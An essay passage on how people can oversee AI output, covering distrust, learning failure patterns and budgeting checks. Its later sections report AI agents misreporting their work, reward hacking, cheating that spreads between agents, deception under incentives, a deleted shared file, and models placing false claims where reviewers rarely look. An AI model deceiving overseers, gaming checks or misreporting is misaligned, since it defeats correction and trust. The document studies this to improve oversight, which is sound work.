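A distrustful person might reject a model's correct answers as well as its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, an explanation, or both.

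People who saw everything followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the overall verdict (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The extra information made people agree with the system more often, with little effect on how well they could tell when it was wrong.

The experiment varied what the AI disclosed and did not try to make anyone distrustful. But if distrust simply reversed this change, then for every 100 cars, people would catch about 2 more of the system's errors and reject about 7 more of its correct verdicts. That ratio is close to the one in the invented example above, where people caught 4 more errors and raised 14 more false alarms.

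Across the experiment, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the most successful group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the system. But always following a system means catching none of its errors, which is unacceptable if a single error could be disastrous.

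People already reject a lot of correct AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person's first judgment, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right.

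In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person about 21 times and wrongly disagreed about 13 times. At these rates, people kept roughly 14 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected and gave up only about 3 right ones. With more distrust, they would have kept some of those 3 right answers, but probably also more than 14 wrong ones. People may have rejected the advice because they were attached to their own answers rather than suspicious of AI, but the number of errors is the same either way.

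Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that does not require anyone to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI each decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this by recombining the recorded judgments. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

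The arrangement was more accurate overall because it made more use of the AI's correct answers. But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than people who received advice, because people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The arrangement that is most accurate on average can therefore be the wrong choice for someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes.

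### Suspicion between people

Psychologists have long studied suspicion in research on lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 participants. On average, people correctly classified 54% of statements as truths or lies, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned toward believing what they heard.

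Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people believe others by default until something triggers suspicion. *Accuracy in Detecting Truths and Lies* (1999), by Levine, Park and McCornack, showed that this makes people's accuracy depend heavily on how many of the statements they hear are true. By the same logic, a suspicious person will do well among liars and badly among honest people, without being better at telling lies from truths.

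Police work offers a test because it gives people both training and reasons for suspicion. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Meissner and Kassin used signal detection theory to reanalyze earlier studies and found that training and experience made people more likely to call a statement a lie but no better at distinguishing lies from truths.

People seldom uncover lies by watching the speaker more suspiciously. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. The students could not report lies they never discovered, but their answers suggest that suspicion is most useful when it leads someone to look for evidence.

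Efforts to protect people from false news have had more mixed results. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap in perceived accuracy between mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a US sample and 17.5% in a highly educated Indian sample, but had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample.

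Other training seems to have produced mostly skepticism. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalyzed studies of online games that teach players the tricks people use to spread false stories. Players became more likely to call any story false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Research on warnings is similarly divided. Nahar and colleagues cite a review that found warning labels reduce belief in misinformation, and a study in which exposure to warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

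*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) offers one way to explain these results. It argues that people have mental abilities that protect them from misinformation, and that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. It compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where treating every passer-by as a threat would make it hard to move. Pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them, but they stay aware of everyone nearby and pay closer attention to anyone who seems distracted or aggressive.

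According to Sperber and colleagues, people exercise this vigilance by judging both the source of a claim, for competence and good intentions, and its content, for fit with what they already believe. Language models make both checks harder. Right and wrong answers come from the same model, so judging the source does not tell a user which answer to doubt. Judging the content requires some knowledge of the subject. This may be why the warning about inaccurate information helped people judging facts about the sun, while most silent defects went unfixed despite the warning about incomplete checks.

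Unlike vigilance, blanket distrust doesn't depend on anything specific in an output. It can make people more alert, but they still need a cue to distinguish the outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

### What happens to distrust over time

Most of these experiments were short. Participants in the first warning experiment typically finished in about 16 minutes, and those who judged the LSAT questions and the jars typically finished in about 10. A developer may use the same agent every day for a year, and would have to stay distrustful through a long run of correct work.

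As models improve, general distrust produces more false alarms for each error caught. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, the suspicious reviewer who flags 70% of wrong outputs and 38% of right ones raises about 2 false alarms for each error caught. If only 2 are wrong, the same reviewer raises 37 false alarms and catches 1 or 2 errors, or about 26 false alarms for each error caught. Because general distrust isn't based on information about the model, a model update doesn't make it outdated, but it also doesn't adjust when the model gets better.

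Some people respond by giving up the tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this disuse partly to distrust that follows past errors. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid automated advice even when it is accurate. Someone who stops using a coding agent won't overlook any of its errors, but will also lose its help. In many jobs, people can't stop using AI because their employer expects them to use it or has planned the workload around it.

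Others keep using the tool but stop checking. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even people with little trust in a model may over-rely on it because they lack the time and attention to check. This would fit the survey in which developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none.

Repeated warnings can speed this up. Bo and colleagues caution that a permanent disclaimer may lose its effect through alarm fatigue, as people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest showing them only when errors are especially likely. Kelley and colleagues also advise companies not to repeat vague warnings to regular users. To follow this advice, a company needs to know when errors are likely, and it can't learn that from a general belief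 that AI is unreliable.

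## Does knowing how a model fails make people better at catching errors?

Knowing how a model fails can help people decide which outputs to suspect. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent kept only the line of output reporting that Biome had checked 236 files, then told the user that everything was clean. That line showed only that Biome had run, and a later check found a formatting error. A developer who knew that agents sometimes misstate the results of checks could have gone straight to Biome's full output, rather than doubting every sentence of the report as someone who distrusts everything would.

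Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a developer has time to check 40. If the developer doubts every claim equally and checks 40 at random, they will find 8 false claims on average. If they know that 16 of the false claims are among the 40 about finished work, they can check those instead and find all 16, with no extra checking or false alarms. Knowing how a model fails can therefore help people tell false claims from true ones, whereas suspicion alone may only make them reject more claims.

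This works only if errors follow a pattern that people can learn, and if people can recognize an error once they look at it.

### How simple does the pattern have to be?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn where an AI system fails. Crowdworkers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves.

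In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player learned to reject its verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player made most of their mistakes in the first half of the game, before working out that color was irrelevant.

Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule (such as red squares) than when they followed two (red squares and small circles). They earned less when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin was always right outside the problem group and wrong at least 70% of the time inside it, more players made the right choice as the game went on. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the group and 15% of the time outside it, players barely improved, and only about half chose correctly.

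The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the problem group, accepting its verdict there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong there. Players had little to gain by trusting it, and an occasional loss of 16 cents could easily discourage them from doing so. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of players, so the results probably overstate how well people in general learn such patterns.

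### Telling people where a system fails

A company can describe these patterns to people so that they don't have to discover them alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 participants in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each participant classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by type of scene, or birds by species. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers plus a short warning whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly. A warning might include the AI's accuracy on that type of item, such as 20%.

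The researchers simulated the AI so they could control where it failed. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one group where it was weak and 1 of 5 in another.

For reviews and birds, people who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

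The warnings clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the weak groups, which contained two similar woodpecker species. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and the warnings eliminated this drop. The participants could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart when they didn't simply follow the AI.

The warnings did not significantly change accuracy on the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But the warnings were easy to use. A review could only be real or fake, so anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer.

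The more consistent effect was that people tended to rely more on the AI when no warning appeared. This made them more accurate, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. A supervisor's overall accuracy can therefore improve even if they catch no more errors. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

### Teaching the pattern in advance

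In an earlier study by Mozannar and two colleagues, participants had to work out and describe for themselves where a simulated AI failed. Only half described the pattern accurately, and that half performed significantly better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore gave participants the descriptions.

The researchers wrote an algorithm that searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, for example as "uncongested highways at night". In each lesson, a participant judges an example and learns whether they and the AI were right. The participant then reads the group's description, sees how accurate people and the AI are on that group, and gets advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

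The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the task, some participants also saw recommendations about when to use the AI.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
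| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised participants' accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042). This is some of the best evidence that teaching people where a system fails improves their decisions. Participants who had no lessons had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the gain came from something the lessons added to it. The summary showed, for instance, that the AI was right 90% of the time when a photograph contained more than five traffic lights but only 62% of the time when it contained one to four.

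It is less clear how much the descriptions of the AI's failures added. Another group practiced on examples and learned whether their answers were right, but never read those descriptions. They reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between them and the people who had the full lessons could easily be chance. Practice may therefore explain much of the gain. People who had the full lessons also chose to use the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%), so some of the improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching errors.

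The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions, although the researchers had deliberately included subjects on which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong or weak. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which already gave people a clue that it might be wrong, and that there was a wide gap in accuracy between people and the model. Someone who learns that a model is bad at a subject still needs a better answer, and these participants got only about half the questions right on their own.

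### What carries over to language models

The most direct test with a language model also had mixed results. Earlier attempts to teach people a model's failure patterns had been disappointing, and Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first checked whether such patterns existed. They grouped the examples in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizable groups on which the model was prone to error. Teaching people about failure patterns then made them better at anticipating the model's errors, but it did not make the person and the model more accurate when working together.

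These results are more encouraging for oversight than they might seem. A person who expects an error but can't supply the right answer will not improve the team's accuracy, but a developer can check for the error by running the code or opening a log. Stringham and colleagues conclude that teaching failure patterns could work but will require better automated methods of finding those patterns.

Language models are also harder to describe than the image classifiers used in much of this research. A classifier does one task, and each answer is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's answer can be partly correct, and that its ability to attempt almost anything can hide its weaknesses in particular areas. Kelly and colleagues' exam showed that a language model's errors can also be inconsistent, much like those of the version of Marvin that players struggled to learn.

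Developers may have more success learning which kinds of claim an AI model gets wrong than learning which topics it gets wrong. The rule "Agents often overstate success" is about as simple as "Marvin fails on small circles", but it is less reliable because many reports of success are true. None of these teaching experiments involved code review. In the closest evidence, Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who evaluated a specific risk usually fixed the silent defect. But they chose those risks themselves, so the result doesn't show that teaching developers a list of risks would work as well.

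### Lessons in how AI works

Teaching people how language models work is easier than keeping a list of each model's failures. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which participants act as a model in training. They choose likely next words, imitate sample answers and pick the response that a reward system would score highest. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to either this tutorial or a video on the history of AI.

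Each participant then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to a children's charity, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured". No real money changed hands. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045).

The experiment did not measure whether people noticed false statements, and someone can refuse to donate without doubting anything the agent wrote. The tutorial group was less easily persuaded in all three scenarios, including the charity one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. This looks more like a change in response bias than in sensitivity, although people who took the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, which would be surprising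 if they had simply become more distrustful of everything.

The tutorial raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy to 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. But these ratings did not predict who would resist persuasion, and the researchers found no sign that literacy explained the tutorial's effect. The tutorial also covered how models persuade people, such as through emotional appeals and personalization, and participants may have benefited from learning about these tactics rather than about how training works.

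Fan and colleagues note that researchers have typically evaluated AI-literacy tools only by asking people how literate they feel. These results are hard to interpret because a lesson can raise people's ratings by making them more confident without making them better at judging AI output. Two studies give some reason to worry about overconfidence. Trust in AI rose after training in Shah and colleagues' study, and was higher among people familiar with AI in Kelley and colleagues' survey. But neither study compared people's confidence with how accurately they judged AI output, so this evidence is only suggestive. Fan and colleagues found that trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the history video.

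Knowing why a model makes errors should help people catch them when the cause predicts where the errors will occur. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of guessing predicts errors about obscure facts, but knowing only that a model predicts the next word does not show where errors are likely. To find out whether causes or known failures are more useful to learn, researchers would have to teach causes to one group and known failures to another, then ask both to find the same errors. Fan and colleagues' study could not answer this because its comparison group watched a history video.

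### A detector built on known failures

Yang and colleagues tested an analogous question on software. They used their four categories of false report to build a detector that reads a coding agent's report and the records of its work, then flags unfaithful claims. For comparison, they gave the same underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

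| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 59.7% | 4.2% | 78.8% |
| Detector based on known failures | 87.0% | 2.2% | 90.9% |

The detector flagged more of the unfaithful claims and fewer of the faithful ones, so it got better at telling them apart and did not just flag more claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code required the user to press a "Load more" button. The detector caught the difference, while the general request produced no clear objection.

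Knowledge of common failures can also make a checker too strict. Another report stated that installing software packages had created a particular file. Installation normally creates that file, so the researchers accepted the claim, but the detector flagged it because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed.

This is only an analogy, because software doesn't get tired or bored as people do. The two methods also differed in more than the categories. The detector had to pick out the checkable claims, compare each with the records and give its evidence, while the general request specified no procedure. Checking the claims one at a time might account for much of the improvement, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the categories' effect.

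Yang and colleagues also turned the categories into questions for human reviewers. For example, when an agent reports that a task is complete, the reviewer should ask which of the required results it has established and under what conditions. When the agent cites a test, the reviewer should ask whether the test covered the version in question. These questions are sensible, but Yang and colleagues have not tested whether asking them helps people catch more false claims.

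### What happens when the model changes

A serious objection to teaching people how a model fails is that this knowledge goes out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out that users learn what a system can do over many interactions, and an update can make what they learned wrong.

Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 tasks correctly, and its user has learned to check exactly the other 20, so the user catches every error. An update then raises the model's score to 90, but its 10 errors are all among the 80 tasks that the user no longer checks. The model now makes half as many errors, but the number the user misses rises from 0 to 10. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which an update to a more accurate model could make the person and the AI perform worse together.

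Companies can reduce this problem. Bansal and colleagues recommend training new models to avoid errors on tasks the old model got right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update. In their satellite and bird tasks, people who saw warnings did better from the start, while others had to discover the AI's weaknesses as they worked. But a company has to find a new model's failures before it can describe them, and users may be relying on the model by then.

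Cabrera and colleagues defend teaching users about a model's known failures, rather than only trying to fix them, on the grounds that developers can't repair a neural network as they would a faulty line of code. Fixing one weakness may need a lot of new training data and can introduce errors elsewhere. Over time, though, developers will probably concentrate on the best-known failures, so the most useful items on a user's list of failures may be the first to go out of date.

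Some knowledge of how models fail should stay useful for longer. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, for example, agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share of the problems over more than a year. A developer who had learned to check those reports would still have found that useful at the end, but knowing which programming tasks a particular model got wrong might no longer have helped.

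### Errors that aren't on the list

A list of known failures could also make people careless about everything else. Participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study relied more on the AI when they saw no warning, which worked well only because the AI was nearly always right on those items. If the researchers had given the AI another weakness without mentioning it, the same habit would have led people to accept more errors.

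General distrust can help people catch errors that a list of known problems omits. A developer who checks 40 of 100 claims at random will catch, on average, 40% of errors of any kind, while one who uses all 40 checks on known problems will catch no other kinds. A company can reduce this risk by saying that its list is incomplete and estimating how often the model is wrong elsewhere, but users then have to remember this when no warning appears.

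People may also learn a pattern too narrowly, like the player who thought that Marvin failed only on small red circles. A more general explanation can help. One participant in Cabrera and colleagues' study, who had seen no warnings, worked out that the AI could identify the broad type of bird but might confuse related species. That explanation covered both groups of birds the AI did poorly on and would have applied well to other similar birds. Understanding why errors happen may be most useful for generalizing in this way, once someone has seen enough errors to know what needs explaining.

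### Recognizing an error

Someone who knows exactly where to look for an error may still not recognize it. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people who were not bilingual struggled to judge machine translations. The errors they notice most easily are often incomplete or unnatural wording. If they learn that a system mistranslates legal terms, they still can't tell whether a fluent sentence contains such an error, but they do know when to ask a translator, which a general warning would not tell them.

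Experience in a field does not always help people tell wrong AI advice from right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the four conditions with AI advice, the tutors rejected about 30% of the wrong advice and 18% of the right advice, while the others rejected about 20% and 11%.

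The tutors caught more of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy was lower (71.6%, compared with 75.5%) because most of the advice they rejected was right. They were more willing to overrule the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Their rejection rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, almost the same as the other group's. The tutors were no more accurate than the others when they worked without AI, so their experience seems to have given them little advantage on this task.

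Knowing how a model fails can help people catch errors by pointing them to a check that requires less skill. A developer may be unable to find a subtle bug in an unfamiliar program, but if they know that agents sometimes report test results from an earlier version of the code, they can look in the log to see whether the tests ran after the last edit.

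## How should limited checking time be spent when some failures are unknown or deliberate?

A developer who knows that agents sometimes report old test results still has to decide whether opening the log is worth the time, and how much time to keep for errors they haven't thought of. The comparison used for permission prompts also applies to any claim a model makes.

Suppose a claim has probability p of being false, and finding the error would prevent harm L. L may be less than the total harm if some of the damage has already happened. A check that finds the error with probability s reduces the expected preventable harm from p × L to p × (1 − s) × L. If the check takes time c, measured in the same units as L, it is worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than c.

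People often think about p and forget s. In the pull-request case, s was close to zero for rerunning the tests but close to 1 for opening the pull request, which took seconds. A quick check with a high s can be worth making even when the claim is probably true.

L varies a lot too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said a new fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Someone who believed this might have released software without the fix. In another report, a wrong count did no harm to the comparison it was part of. Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely, not only when something looks suspicious, and checking most closely the claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy.

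Few developers can put numbers on p, s and L, but a rough ranking is often enough. When time is short, they should start with the checks that have the highest p × s × L per minute.

### An invented example with 20 claims

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes to check an agent's report, which contains 20 equally important claims. The reviewer believes that each of the five claims about finished work is 30% likely to be false, and that each of the other fifteen, which are routine, is 2% likely to be false. On these figures, the report contains 5 × 0.30 + 15 × 0.02 = 1.8 false claims on average.

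The reviewer could spend three minutes on every claim or twelve minutes on each of the five risky claims. We assume that a three-minute check finds 20% of errors and a twelve-minute check finds 80%. The table also includes a plan in which the reviewer replaces one of the five long checks with an equally long check of a randomly chosen routine claim. The last column shows the results if the reviewer has the two error rates reversed.

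| Plan | Errors caught on average if the reviewer is right | If the rates are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on all 20 claims | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Twelve minutes on each of the five suspected claims | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Twelve minutes on four suspected claims and one random routine claim | 0.98 | 0.30 |

If the reviewer is right about where the errors are, concentrating on the suspected claims catches more than three times as many errors as spreading the time evenly. The even plan would do better only if a three-minute check could find more than two thirds of errors. But if the reviewer is wrong, the concentrated plan catches almost nothing, even though the report now contains 4.6 false claims on average.

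The example assumes that all errors do equal harm. A risky claim is 15 times as likely to be false as a routine one, so a routine claim should be checked first if an error in it would do more than 15 times as much damage. This might be true of a claim that the backups work.

### What a random check buys

A reviewer who moves one long check to a random routine claim catches 0.22 fewer errors per report if their beliefs are right, and 0.22 more if the rates are reversed. On a single report, then, they should expect the random check to catch more errors only if they think the rates are probably reversed, and in that case they should choose a different plan anyway.

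The random check is useful mainly for what the reviewer learns from it over many reports. If routine claims really are 2% likely to be false, ten random checks over ten reports have about a 15% chance of finding any errors. If the true figure is 30%, the chance is about 94%. A reviewer who finds two or three errors this way has good reason to change the plan.

If the rates were reversed, a reviewer who spent fifty long checks on the suspected claims and made no random checks would find about one error instead of the expected twelve. The reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had become more reliable, although almost all of its errors were in claims that nobody had checked. A model update could reverse the rates by fixing the known failures and introducing others.

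A reviewer doesn't need to do a random check on every report. Doing one on every fifth report would reduce the average number of errors missed as a result to about 0.04 per report, though the reviewer would learn more slowly. They should use a random number to pick the claim, because people who choose for themselves will probably pick one that looks odd. They should also record the results. Most random checks will find nothing, and people become less willing to report errors when errors are rare.

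### When errors depend on where people look

The example so far assumes that the reviewer's choices don't affect where errors occur. But a model that misleads on purpose may put false claims where people don't usually check. Suppose a report contains one deliberately false claim, among the routine ones. A reviewer who always checks the same five suspected claims will never find it. A reviewer who picks five of the 20 claims at random has a 5/20 × 0.8 = 20% chance of finding it, wherever it is. Over ten such reports, the chance of finding at least one of the false claims is 89%.

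Random checking is an inefficient way to catch ordinary mistakes, however. In the original example, five random long checks would catch 0.36 errors on average, compared with 1.2 for the five targeted ones. A reviewer who worries about both ordinary mistakes and deliberate deception can reasonably aim most checks at known weaknesses and choose the rest at random.

A misleading model may shape its report to satisfy the reader, so reading the report is less likely to expose an error. This makes evidence that the model didn't write, such as the output of a testing tool, relatively more valuable.

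If developers reward a model for passing a check, training may favor whatever errors the check misses, whether or not the model has intentions or can lie. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to show this effect with two small, now long-outdated models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

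After the training, the evaluators approved more of the models' output, but the output was hardly more accurate. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

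The programming task suggests how this might happen. Wen and colleagues noticed that people tended to test programs with a few simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Some of the trained model's wrong programs then passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made evaluators depend more on their tests.

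These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. Their full write-up reports that the model's accuracy rose above 70% in the corrected version, and that it no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. Because they reran only one experiment, and used a newer model, they have not shown that every original result was wrong. But the 24- and 18-point increases are no longer reliable estimates of what this training does.

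In a LessWrong version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The argument is still plausible, but it needs better evidence than the 2024 experiments provide.

Some newer research bears on whether models respond to the checks they expect. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post about models that exploit the way a task is scored, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behavior depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents learned that the experimenter would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of them cheated to pass.

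Vaid also found that cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A reviewer who catches one agent cheating should therefore raise their estimate of p for every agent that saw its work, and check those agents next.

### Pressure and incentives

People who believe that models lie may expect them to do so for human reasons, such as fear of failure. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested how circumstances affect deception by agents. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added one of four conditions:

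- **Pressure:** the agent faces a bad consequence, such as replacement if it misses a deadline.
- **Incentive:** the agent can gain something by appearing to succeed, such as a higher ranking.
- **Opportunity:** nobody will verify part of the work.
- **Conflict:** the agent has goals that pull against each other, such as reporting accurately and preserving an earlier conclusion.

Xu and colleagues counted a response as deceptive if, in pursuit of its goal, the agent misrepresented facts it had in front of it. For example, an agent might claim to have downloaded a file after its tool reported that the file did not exist. The table shows averages across nine models, most of them released in 2026.

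| Type of task | Deceptive without the added condition | Deceptive with it |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with several updates | 31.3% | 87.0% |

In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. A supervisor who is suspicious only when an agent faces a deadline may therefore be watching for the wrong thing. Every model also deceived more when verification was missing, which is another reason to check some claims that people normally don't check.

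Good behavior in ordinary conditions was a poor guide to behavior under temptation. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 was deceptive in 3.1% of cases without an added condition and 99.6% with one. Adding more conditions didn't always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only an incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of cases. When they also added pressure, conflict and opportunity, this fell to 19.3%, because the model refused the task much more often. They tested this on only one model and added the conditions in only one order.

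Xu and colleagues designed the scenarios to tempt agents to deceive, so these percentages do not predict how often agents deceive people at work. A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases. Neither the model nor the annotators could tell whether a false report was deliberate or careless. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the rates.

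Coding tasks had the lowest average rate of deception once the conditions were added. Xu and colleagues suggest that tests make false claims about code easier to expose, though they didn't vary the tests to check this. Rates also differed widely between models. With an added condition, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 64% of coding tasks and GLM 5.3-Flash in 11%.

### Which model is it?

Models differ so much in how often they cheat that no single theory of how "AI" behaves can be accurate. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example,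 an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using.

Models from the same company can cheat at different rates, so knowing who made a model isn't enough to predict how often it will cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A GPT-6.2 Astra user and a Gemini 3.8 Flash user could form opposite theories of AI from experience, and each could be right about their own model.

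Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the model cheats. Suppose a ten-minute check finds 80% of cheating, and undetected cheating wastes two hours. If the model cheats 0.8% of the time, the check saves less than one minute on average, so it isn't worthwhile, but at 62.8% it saves an hour.

These costs are invented, and developers would need to adjust the tracker's rates before using them in their own calculations. Cheating also differs from false reporting, since an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and admit it. Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. These problems make small differences in rank unreliable, but they couldn't plausibly account for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

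Measured rates also depend on what the testers can detect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to count cheating in its evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. A low measured rate is a good reason to check less often, but not to stop checking.

### Making checks cheaper and better aimed

Developers can find more errors in the same hour by making each check faster or more likely to catch one. One way is to have agents link each claim in a report to the record that supports it. Yang and colleagues propose that agents state, for each claim, the version of the work it concerns, the conditions under which they checked it, the supporting record and anything that remains unchecked. For the plugin that hung, an accurate report would have stated that the plugin started with a simulated client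 and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

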